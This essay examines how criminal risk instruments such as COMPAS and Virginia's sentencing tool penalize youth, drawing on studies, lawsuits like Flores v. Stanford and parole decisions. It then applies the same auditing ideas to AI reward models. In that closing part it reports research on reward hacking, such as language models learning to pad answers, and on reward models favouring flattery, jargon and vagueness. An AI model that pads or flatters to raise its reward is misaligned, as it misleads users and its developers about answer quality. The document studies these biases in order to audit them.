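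| Federal pretrial instrument (PTRA) | 2 | 2 for five or more felony convictions |
| Static-99, sex offending by men | 2 | 1 for any earlier conviction for non-sexual violence |
| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 for three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, drugs | 8 | 5 for three adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, sex offences | 12 | 8 for two or more felony arrests and up to three misdemeanour arrests |

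In every row, being 18 adds at least as many points as the criminal record beside it. But each comparison uses a single criminal history item, and an instrument may have several, so the table doesn't show that age outweighs a person's whole record. Not all instruments rely on age this heavily. The tools that Ohio and Indiana use for community supervision have no age item, and their tools for prison placement and release give age a fairly low weight.

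COMPAS is not unusual in penalizing youth, but its penalty is harder to examine than Virginia's. Anyone can find Virginia's 21-point youth penalty for fraud and larceny cases on a worksheet, whereas two law professors needed a public records request to roughly estimate the equivalent in COMPAS.

### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in January 2020, think that analyses like Stevenson and Slobogin's are unsound because so many of COMPAS's inputs are missing from the data. They also object that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models. If they mean that those models forced a straight line on age, they are mistaken, because the models' separate terms for each year of age can follow a curve. Their objection about missing inputs is stronger, and they designed their own method to avoid that problem.

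They looked only at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone arrested for the first time who has no points for anything else. Comparing these people isolates age even if the missing inputs are correlated with it. A computer calculates the scores, so they should contain no noise apart from typing errors. Under the published formula, the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

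They found a curve instead. In their 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues approximate the curve for the violence score with four straight segments:

| Age | Fall in the lowest violence score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.6 | 0.070 |
| 34.6 to 48.4 | 0.040 |
| Over 48.4 | 0.025 |

Each additional year of age lowers the score about eight times as much at 19 as at 60. The general score also falls more slowly at older ages, dropping by 0.056 a year up to age 33 but only 0.021 a year after 50.

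The formulas behind the segments give a lowest violence score of −1.88 at age 18, −2.08 at 19, −2.86 at 25 and −3.77 at 40. In the composite norm group in the company's guide, the low band ends at −2.0, so a person with no record and no other risk factors would be medium risk at 18 and low risk at 19. Broward County may use a different norm group, so this doesn't show what label any real defendant got there. But it suggests that age alone could put a first-time defendant in a higher band.

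The method assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms, that inputs other than the two ages never lower it, and that at most ages the data include at least one person with the lowest possible value on all those other inputs. Rudin and colleagues could check this last assumption only in part. For the violence score, they had eight of the nine items on history of violence and three of the five on past noncompliance, but none of the twelve on work and education.

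The work and education items could produce a false curve. Teenagers have had little time to finish school or hold a job, so the data may contain no 18-year-olds with a zero on that scale, though it contains plenty of 30-year-olds with one. If every 18-year-old had at least 0.4 points from it, the lowest score at 18 would be 0.4 too high, and a formula with fixed age weights would look unusually steep among teenagers. Rudin and colleagues think the lowest values are likely to occur at most ages, because each item has only a few possible answers and the least risky ones are common. However, this assumption is least safe for teenagers, where their curve is steepest.

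Rudin and colleagues also fitted the curves to only 92 people for the violence score and 100 for the general score. They had first removed fewer than ten people per score who fell more than 0.05 below a preliminary curve, assuming that their recorded ages were wrong. Removing the lowest points is risky because those points determine the result. In the chart for the general score, several of the removed points seem to lie on a straight line, as the company's documentation would predict. Rudin and colleagues respond that this line is no longer the lower edge once the outliers with criminal records are included.

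The journal published the paper with several invited discussion pieces and a rejoinder. Rudin and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot verify the paper's hypotheses, and only the company can settle the matter. They also acknowledge that a formula with a fixed weight on age could produce a curved pattern when an agency applies it to real people. Missing school and work items should matter less among older defendants, so they are less likely to explain the flattening after about 25 than the steep drop before 22.

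Even if the curve is exactly right, it shows the combined effect of current age and age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues describe it as COMPAS's dependence on age, but it is based on people for whom the two ages are the same. Based on these two ages alone, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 18 would score the same as someone first arrested at 51 if only current age mattered. That score is −4.16, about the lowest in the guide's norm group. If only age at first arrest mattered, he would score the same as an 18-year-old, −1.88, which is medium. The curve is consistent with both extremes and everything between them, so it cannot show whether the youth penalty has worn off by the time a juvenile lifer reaches middle age.

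### What the age curve did to the argument about race

The shape of the curve also affected the dispute over race. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica had run a regression and concluded that black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than others with the same criminal history, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues argue that this regression assumed the wrong relationship between age and COMPAS score.

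Such a mistake can look like racial bias. If scores rise steeply among teenagers, a regression that allows only a gentle slope will predict scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. If black defendants in the data are also younger than white defendants, the regression will attribute part of the shortfall to race, because race helps to predict age. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. This result weakens ProPublica's claim but doesn't prove the opposite, because it depends on the same assumptions as the curve.

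They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS under ProPublica's definition. An instrument that penalizes youth can therefore have unequal error rates between races even if it doesn't use race. An agency that removed a youth-linked item to comply with a parole rule might also reduce a racial disparity, as the Justice Department hoped to do when it dropped age at first arrest from PATTERN.

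Criminal history seemed to matter less than one might expect, which fits Stevenson and Slobogin's figure of about 20 per cent. Rudin and colleagues found many defendants with long records and low scores. They couldn't tell whether staff had entered the wrong data, the software had miscalculated, or the scores were correct under the secret formula.

### *Flores v. Stanford*

The New York class action on behalf of juvenile lifers was a chance to replace these inferences with the actual weights. The plaintiffs sued the state's parole commissioners in March 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the court dismissed some of their claims in September 2019 but let them continue to seek a declaration that the parole board's practices violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

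COMPAS was only one part of the case. The plaintiffs argued that it sometimes treats youth as an aggravating factor, and that the commissioners relied on it without knowing how it counts youth. Their main example was L'Mani Delima, who was convicted at 13. At 26 he had a high score for "Risk of Felony Violence", and the board had refused him parole three times.

An instrument like S would penalize someone in his position for both his current age and his early first arrest, and only the penalty for his current age would shrink as he got older.

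In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the norm group data, which the company used to build its models and to translate scores for parole hearings, and the regression models for the general and violence scores. Northpointe then objected to letting the plaintiffs' expert see them. The expert was Cynthia Rudin, the lead author of the study of lowest scores. She had said publicly that the company should be put out of business, and Northpointe argued that giving her the documents would threaten its existence.

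In its *Opinion & Order* of 28 September 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection. Rudin's comments troubled Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy, but the judge found little risk that Rudin would leak the material, since Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to follow the confidentiality rules. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand the documents without her. Northpointe's earlier disclosures had confirmed that age affects the scores but had not shown by how much.

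Northpointe also argued that the design of COMPAS hardly mattered, because every named plaintiff except Delima had favourable risk scores when the board refused him parole. McCarthy replied that the plaintiffs' claim didn't depend on each of them having a high score. He is right about the arithmetic, since a favourable score can still include a youth penalty. Applicant D in the worked audit had a favourable score of 46, which included 4.5 points for his early arrest. But Northpointe's argument is stronger on harm. If the board refused most of the plaintiffs despite favourable scores, a youth penalty in those scores probably wasn't the reason.

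The plaintiffs filed a new version of their claims in June 2022, the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022). Delima was no longer a named plaintiff. The example was now Demetrius Bennett, who was 15 at the time of his crime and had a medium score for felony violence in 2013, when he was in his mid-thirties. The plaintiffs attributed this to his youth and said that current age was one of the most important determinants of the score. They also listed other ways that COMPAS counts youth against people:

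- having had no job before prison
- being unmarried
- age at the first offence
- contact with the juvenile justice system at a very young age.

The first two matter because a boy of 15 is very unlikely to have had a steady job or a wife. An auditor who edited only the age entries in Bennett's file would miss any points he got for lacking them, which is the forbidden-pathway problem again. Fixing this would require deciding what reference value is fair for someone who went to prison at 15, and that is a question about the rule rather than the software.

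More than a year after the court ordered Northpointe to produce the models, the plaintiffs still made most of these claims "on information and belief", meaning they believed the claims but didn't claim to know them first-hand. This doesn't show that the models failed to support the claims, because a court order barred everyone from filing the models' contents publicly.

In February 2023 the court told both sides to discuss a settlement. It refused to certify the class before ruling on a motion the state was expected to file. The two sides were in mediation that May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, with no winner and no relief granted. The clearest result so far is the parole board's 2025 proposal to give youth great weight, which followed talks with the plaintiffs and does not mention COMPAS. No court appears to have ruled on whether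 the tool penalizes people for having offended as juveniles, and no finding by Rudin from the compelled documents appears to be public.

### Secrecy and access to the weights

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man whose judge had considered his COMPAS score argued that this violated due process because he couldn't test the scientific validity of a secret formula, the score came from data about groups rather than about him, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but told lower courts to keep the concerns in mind and not to let the score determine a sentence.

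Loomis did not raise age, but the court's reasoning would make an argument about age harder. The court accepted the use of sex partly because the sentencing judge had considered many factors. Stevenson and Slobogin give this as an example of how easily a judge can accept a factor because it is one of many. Their figures counter that reasoning, since age is only one of five inputs in the published violence formula but is associated with more than half of the variation in scores.

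The plaintiffs in *Flores* got further because they asked for less. They didn't have to prove that secrecy was unconstitutional to see the models. In a federal civil case, documents only have to be relevant to a claim, and trade secrets have no absolute privilege. A judge weighs one side's need for the documents against the harm disclosure could do to their owner. Until the hearing, the plaintiffs had accepted that the weights were a trade secret. McCarthy ruled that it was too late to change their position, so the court never decided the question.

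Rudin's access was limited to paper documents, which she could not copy, scan or manipulate. She could discuss them only with a short list of approved people, could not use them in her other research, and has to destroy her notes when the case ends. These terms should allow her to read the age weights from the regression models and work out by hand how much an early first arrest adds. They are much less suitable for studying the norm group data, because checking whether thousands of records include enough people like the plaintiffs is best done by computer.

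The people who could publish their results therefore worked without the weights, which others obtained but cannot publish. Neither *Loomis* nor *Flores* gives prisoners in general a right to see how a score counts their age. Rudin and colleagues think that agencies should stop buying secret instruments. They accept that a company needs some protection to justify years of research, but point out that simple public models predict reoffending about as well, and that academics will build them at no cost to the justice system. They also worry about errors, since mistakes in criminal records have led to incorrect COMPAS scores that people could not correct after the decision.

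Stevenson and Slobogin would accept a list of the most influential factors. They believe that courts could force companies to disclose such a list, and that a state could otherwise build its own instrument, as Pennsylvania has done.

An agency that already uses COMPAS, such as a parole board, may not need the weights to test the effect of age. Its staff enter a person's details and receive a score, so unless the contract with the vendor forbids it, they could enter a test file twice, with a first arrest at 17 and then at 25, and compare the raw scores. Repeating this across a few hundred files would answer the question the *Flores* plaintiffs have spent years on.

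Publishing weights doesn't guarantee anyone will look at them. Virginia puts its points on public worksheets, but its judges don't learn how a score was calculated unless they ask. In a survey of the state's judges that Stevenson and Slobogin cite, only 29 per cent said they were very familiar with their risk instrument, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

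## What judges and parole boards do with the score

Defenders of risk scores that penalize youth usually argue that the score only measures danger, and that a judge or parole board will weigh youth in the person's favour afterwards. Researchers can test whether judges and parole boards do this. Judges in Virginia did go easier on young defendants than the state's instrument recommended, but introducing the instrument still left young defendants worse off relative to older ones. Juvenile lifers in New York allege a different failure, in which the parole board praised their low scores and refused to release them anyway.

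### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to divert 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk instrument to choose them. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for certain drug, larceny and fraud cases. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation. In the version used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only nine.

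*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, two groups that should be alike in most other ways. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the tool's recommendation, but they followed it in only 44 per cent of cases. In an earlier survey, one judge had dismissed the tool, replying "I also don't go to psychics" when asked about it.

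Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants under 23 with older defendants who had the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. The younger defendants were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter than those of comparable older defendants.

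Judges were probably showing young defendants mercy rather than correcting the score's forecasts. To correct a forecast, a judge would have to recognize that a particular 20-year-old was less dangerous than his score implied. Stevenson and Doleac tested for this by building their own risk score from a wider set of records. Their score did not predict which defendants judges would treat more leniently than the official score recommended, and including it hardly changed the estimated discount for youth. However, a judge may notice things in court that no record contains.

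To find out how much this leniency mattered, Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentencing by strict rule. Everyone below the cut-off avoided jail and prison, while those above it got a sentence predicted from the risk score and the guidelines alone, so people who matched on both got the same sentence regardless of age. The table shows the estimated effects on young defendants relative to older ones.

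| | Chance of jail or prison | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23, actual effect of adopting the tool | +4 points | +12% |
| Under 23, strict compliance (2019 paper) | +15 points | +45% or +53% |
| Under 23, strict compliance defined in four ways (2023 appendix) | +8 to +16 points | +23% to +74% |
| Under 30, actual effect | +3.5 points | +11% |
| Under 30, strict compliance (2023 appendix) | +9 points | +33% |

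The 2019 paper gives two figures for sentence length, and the appendix shows that the result depends heavily on the definition of "compliance". For example, the effect is smaller if low-risk people whom the guidelines would send to prison get a year in jail instead of going free. But under every definition, strict compliance would have widened the gap between young and old more than the tool did in practice.

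Much of that wider gap would have come from older people avoiding jail or prison. Under the definition closest to the 2019 simulation, the chance of jail or prison falls by 7 percentage points overall. Since about 27 per cent of these defendants were under 23, this implies a fall of roughly 12 points for older defendants and a rise of about 4 for younger ones. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe a similar trade-off between less incarceration overall and longer sentences for youth.

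The defence of the score is therefore about half right in Virginia. Judges did add a discount for youth, which offset most but not all of the harm that strict compliance would have done. Since the tool had no detectable effect on the overall incarceration rate, the 4-point relative increase probably means that some young people went to jail who would otherwise have stayed out. The discount also can't have been a careful correction in every case, because few of the state's judges were very familiar with how the instrument worked, and a judge who doesn't know that the form added 13 points for being under 30 can't know how much to take off.

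Leaving mitigation to judges has other drawbacks. In the appendix's fullest comparison, black defendants got sentences about 13 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. An agency that relies on judges' discretion to protect the young has to accept the other effects of that discretion. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Leniency towards the young may be one reason, because it kept many of the highest scorers out of jail. The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of only 0.58. Their own model, which used far more information, reached 0.59.

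The evidence also has limits. Most felony convictions in Virginia result from guilty pleas, so some of the leniency may have come from prosecutors rather than judges. About 30 per cent of the people who seemed eligible for an assessment never had one.

### Low scores and refusals in New York

A parole board can agree that someone is low risk and still refuse release. New York law allows this if release would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* in *Flores v. Stanford* describes how the board treated six people convicted of murder for crimes they committed when they were 15 to 17. The table gives the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court appears to have tested at trial.

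| Plaintiff | Age at crime | COMPAS scores | Refusal | What the decision said about youth | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Flores | 17 | Low on every scale | October 2017 | Age, family situation and immaturity "noted" | Released 2018 |
| Lawrence Bartley | 17 | Low overall | September 2017 | Nothing | Released 2018 |
| Demetrius Bennett | 15 | Mostly low | September 2017 | He was 15 and followed his friends and their uncle | Released 2018 |
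| Antonio Roman | 17 | Low on every scale | September 2016 | Age and diminished culpability "considered" | Released 2018 |
| Vintarra Martin | 16 | Low for felony violence, medium for history of violence | April 2021 | Nothing quoted | Still in prison in June 2022 |
| Terrance Anderson | 16 | Mostly low | April 2021 | Nothing quoted | Released 2022 |

The panel praised Bartley's "exceptional packet" and low COMPAS score but concluded that he would probably break the law again. According to the complaint, it gave no basis for that conclusion. Seven months later, the board released him, citing his low scores, his age at the time of the crime and his growth since.

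The plaintiffs say the only new factor in Bartley's and Flores's cases was that both men had sued the board. But the board's new regulation on youth took effect three weeks after Bartley's refusal and could explain some of the change. It explains Flores's case less well, because the board refused him a month after the regulation took effect and released him seven months later. The board's appeals unit had also ordered new interviews for both men on procedural grounds, and a second panel can take a different view of the same file.

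Roman's case shows how little can count as "considering" youth. According to the complaint, the only discussion of his age at the interview was the remark that "17-year-olds have somewhat of a diminished capacity compared to adults". When he appealed, the appeals unit replied that the board had discussed the matter thoroughly.

The complaint also says, citing testimony by the board's chairwoman, that only one commissioner on each panel has the full file. The others have a shorter set with a summary sheet, the COMPAS report, and the criminal and disciplinary records. Personal statements and letters of support are only in the full file, although every commissioner's vote counts equally. If this is accurate, every commissioner gets the score, but much of the evidence of growth that is supposed to balance it goes to only one. Panels hear 20 to 35 cases a day, and the plaintiffs say deliberations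 typically last two to five minutes.

Lawyers chose these six cases for a lawsuit, so the cases can't show how often the board acts this way. They do show that correcting a score may not help, since the board could still deny parole because of the seriousness of the crime.

### *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board*

Jose Rodriguez, who is serving a life sentence in Massachusetts for a rape he committed at 16, took the parole board to court after it refused his fourth request for release. *Appellant Rodriguez Brief* (2022) argued that the board must use an instrument suited to the person and the offence, and that the LS/CMI is not suited to people who offended as juveniles. It also argued that he had a due process right to see his full scores, because nobody can challenge a test from a heavily redacted summary.

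EPIC supported him and added that the LS/CMI's 54 factors don't predict especially well even for ordinary parole applicants. In its *Amicus Brief* (2022), the Committee for Public Counsel Services asked instead for an individual explanation whenever the board denies parole to someone serving a life sentence for a juvenile crime. That would help an auditor as well as the applicant, since a stock phrase doesn't show how the board weighed youth.

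In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the board's refusal to parole Rodriguez. The court asks whether such decisions are consistent with a juvenile offender's right under the state constitution to a meaningful opportunity for parole. The ruling left the board free to keep using the LS/CMI for juvenile lifers, but it isn't evidence that the tool works for them.

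The score may have made little difference in Rodriguez's case. According to the court's opinion, the board considered a "risk and needs assessment" along with an expert's report and his work, treatment and religious practice in prison. The reasons reprinted in Universal Hub's *Court upholds continued imprisonment for man convicted of Brookline rape in 1976* concern the rape, two serious sexual assaults he committed while on bail, and several failed attempts at sex offender treatment before he completed it. On those facts, a board could refuse him with or without a high score. But an applicant who sees only a redacted scoresheet can't tell how much the score mattered.

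In a 2025 decision about a different man, the Massachusetts Parole Board stated that it may grant parole only after considering a risk and needs assessment.

### Learning a board's weight on youth from its decisions

A board's written reasons may not show how it treats youth, but its past decisions can. An auditor can fit a model to them in much the same way that a developer fits a risk instrument to past arrests, with release instead of re-arrest as the outcome. Suppose that an invented board's decisions follow this formula:

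log odds of release = 4.75 − 0.1S + 0.6Y

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of release to the chance of refusal. S is the score from the invented instrument, and Y is 1 for someone who offended before 18 and 0 for anyone else. The positive weight on Y means this board counts youth in the applicant's favour. The table applies the formula to the two 40-year-old applicants, one first arrested at 17 and the other at 35.

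| Applicant | Score S | Allowance for youth | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrested at 35 | 47.5 | 0 | 50% |
| First arrested at 17, if the board made no allowance | 56.5 | 0 | 29% |
| First arrested at 17, under the board's formula | 56.5 | +0.6 | 43% |
| First arrested at 17, scored as if arrested at 35 | 47.5 | +0.6 | 65% |

The man arrested at 17 is less likely to be released than the man arrested at 35, because the 9 extra points in his score lower his chances more than the board's allowance raises them. An auditor would have to examine both the score and the allowance to find this. One who only compared applicants with equal scores would correctly report that the board favours people who offended young. To satisfy a rule that youth must improve someone's chances overall, the board would have to raise its allowance above 0.9 or stop counting those 9 points.

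Real decisions are harder to model. If the data cover only juvenile lifers, Y is 1 for everyone and the model can't estimate Y's weight, so the auditor also needs data on people who offended as adults. The two groups may differ in ways the file doesn't record, such as how convincingly they speak about their crimes. Hearing transcripts can fill some of these gaps, although they mostly cover what the commissioners chose to ask about.

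In *The Recon Approach* (2021), Bell, Hong, McKeown and Voss propose using machine learning on California's parole transcripts to find patterns in past decisions and pick out unusual cases for people to reconsider, rather than to predict who will reoffend. California is a good place to try this because its board must give youth "great weight", and Bell has separately studied the state's youth offender hearings. A fitted model could show whether youth makes release more likely there after accounting for other facts.

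The same model would be a poor guide to future decisions because training makes it match the board's past decisions as closely as possible. If the board has ignored youth, the best-fitting weight on youth is zero, and if the board has held youth against people, the weight is negative. The model would then be rated accurate for copying the board's mistake. If boards tend to write that youth is "noted" just before they refuse someone, a model that reads text may also learn to treat any mention of youth as a sign of refusal.

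One advantage of imitation is consistency. If some panels give youth a lot of weight and others give it none, a model will apply something like the average to everyone. That average could still fall well short of what the law requires, particularly if most of the training decisions predate a rule such as New York's 2025 proposal.

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus trained a model to predict arrests after release and compared its rankings with the New York board's choices. They estimated that the board could have released many more people without raising the arrest rate, which is consistent with the complaint's claim that the board refuses low-risk applicants. But this comparison counts every departure from the risk ranking as a loss, including any the board makes for youth. Stevenson and Doleac similarly think earlier research on judges mistook some deliberate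 leniency for bad prediction. A board that followed a ranking based on arrests would also repeat the result of the Virginia simulation.

### When the score alone is not enough

An audit of the score is most useful where the score determines the decision, as it does for many prisoners under Louisiana's TIGER rule. Where people can depart from the score, as under New York's proposed parole rule and California's existing one, a rule about the decision requires auditing the decision itself.

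For such an audit, an agency should keep the raw score, the points from youth-linked items, the person's age at the crime, each vote and the written reasons. The auditor can then estimate the effect of youth among people with equal scores, which shows how much the board itself adds or subtracts for youth. Repeating the estimate with the youth points removed from the score shows whether the board's adjustment outweighs those points.

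Samples will often be too small. An auditor would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 43 and 50 per cent in the invented example. New York has only hundreds of juvenile lifers, and repeat hearings for the same person don't add people to the sample.

An experiment can avoid this problem. Stevenson and Doleac describe a 2019 study by Skeem and colleagues, who gave practising judges invented cases and found that risk scores widened the gap in sentences between richer and poorer defendants. Parole commissioners could likewise read versions of the same invented file, with the age at the crime given as 17 or 35 and the score shown or hidden. This would apply a counterfactual edit to the board instead of the formula. Commissioners may be more generous when no real prisoner is involved, so a good result would be weak evidence that they follow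 the rule in practice, though a bad result would be stronger evidence that they don't.

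## Applying the audit to reward models and language models

A language model could read the same invented files as a parole commissioner and give each applicant a risk rating. An auditor could change the age at the crime from 17 to 35 and see whether the rating changed. But the model reads the whole file rather than a form with an item for age. If the file also says that the applicant's mother drove him to the police station and that he missed his school exams, he will still seem young after the auditor changes the number.

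The rationale is also harder to test. Under New York's proposed parole rule, youth should count "in favor of release", so an auditor knows which direction to check. Developers of language models usually work from a rubric or specification based on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which don't determine whether a longer answer should score higher. The auditor may also not know which features to test, because nobody can list every feature of a text as one can list PATTERN's 15 items.

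The closest counterpart of a risk instrument is a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs. Developers use these scores to train the language model. Risk instruments and reward models both reduce a complicated case to one number, and both learn from past human decisions or behaviour.

### How preferences become a score

To build a reward model, a developer shows raters pairs of answers to the same question and records which answer they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

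chance that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly.

Training gives weight to anything that helps predict the raters' choices, even if the rubric doesn't mention it. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 words. An answer with 200 words of padding gains a point, so the formula gives it a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to the same answer without padding. If the padded answer also contains a mistake that lowers its score by 0.8 points, it still has a 55 per cent chance. A language model trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting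 a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.

### Length, flattery and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and produced two answers to each question that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. They then compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

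Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. The models chose answers with lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so they disagreed in only about 15 per cent of cases. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not a fault in itself.

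The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, though the models and people often disagreed about which ones to choose. The language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. How to judge these results depends on whether the stated rationale is the raters' preferences or the rubric. If the rubric forbids flattery, a reward model that chooses flattering answers as often as people do still breaks it.

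Some of these features look like reversed factors. On average, people slightly tended to choose answers without them (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose answers with them (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, perhaps because experts use jargon and also write better answers. With only 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

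The researchers tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as the worse one. The models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

Correcting a bias can also create the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. Padding the correct answer should not change how often a reward model prefers it to the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but often chose the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct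 one was padded.

A rubric might reasonably ask for short answers, but it's hard to imagine one that would put brevity above getting the sum right.

Simple correlations would not have shown this reversal. On a general benchmark, one of the newer models gave longer answers somewhat higher scores (rank correlation 0.27), even though it penalized padding in the controlled test, perhaps because the longer answers in the benchmark were better. The marginal plot for the variant instrument R was misleading in the same way.

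### Rewriting an answer twice

To separate length from quality, an auditor needs pairs of answers that differ in length and nothing else. A language model can write such pairs cheaply, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way to correct for this, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used. The method is to rewrite each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and then compare the two rewrites. For an answer that has the feature to begin with,

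effect = r(rewritten twice) − r(rewritten once)

For an answer without the feature, the subtraction goes the other way round. The auditor averages the results over many answers.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model that gives lower scores for typing errors and presumably isn't affected by the first letter. One review scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but kept the correct spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites instead gives the correct difference of zero.

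As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those from the double rewrite stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

For several leading reward models, simply comparing longer and shorter answers gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from poor measurement. They also found that a reward model whose developer had tried to correct an earlier model's length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalize complexity. These results are compatible with the large effects that Fein and colleagues found, because the two teams tested different models and different kinds of answers.

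The double rewrite works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. Spelling corrections meet this condition, but the changes that come with altering a person's age in a parole file might not. A language model asked to make the applicant 35 at the time of the crime may give him a job and a wife, and when asked to make him 17 again, it may put him back in school. These changes won't cancel out. An auditor has to decide whether they belong to the effect of youth and write the decision into the rewriting instructions. The same question applies to the points Demetrius Bennett may have received for having had no job before he went to prison at 15.

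### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An auditor can try every possible age at first arrest in a parole file. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

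Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results, with one ranking "LOVE" first and the other "freedom". The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 volunteers made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.29 between the models and the volunteers, and 0.55 among the models.

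The most worrying results concern groups of people. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 entries, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In a related search for short phrases, one model gave some of its lowest scores to answers containing "Jews", whether the question asked for the greatest thing ever or the worst. If the model had simply treated the word as negative, it should have given those answers high scores on the second question. Christian and colleagues think such terms appear too often in the rejected examples that developers use to make models harmless, so the reward model penalizes any mention of the group. The volunteers don't represent the public, but that can't explain low scores on both questions.

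As with early arrests in places where police watch teenagers closely, the developer may never have intended a penalty.

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that earlier model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama with others built from Google's Gemma. The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma group to words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models on identical preference data. An auditor who examined only the raters' choices would miss this difference, just as someone who read only the COMPAS formula would miss the effect of the norm group on the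 final decile.

One-word answers to odd questions are very different from how people use language models, and nobody can score every possible paragraph. The method is most useful for finding suspicious terms that an auditor can then test in realistic text.

### Factors nobody suspected

An auditor has to know which feature to change before she can use a double rewrite. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a feature the user doesn't know about. They tried three kinds of explanation, including attributions, on image models trained to rely demonstrably on a planted cue. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what the cue was, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. The attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue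 that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed part of this, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues, but acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to compare explanations.

More recent methods automatically list features that a reward model may be rewarding undeservedly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and found six such features, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. It then used these features to retrain three reward models. All three improved on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability, which suggests that at least some of the features had been earning undeserved reward.

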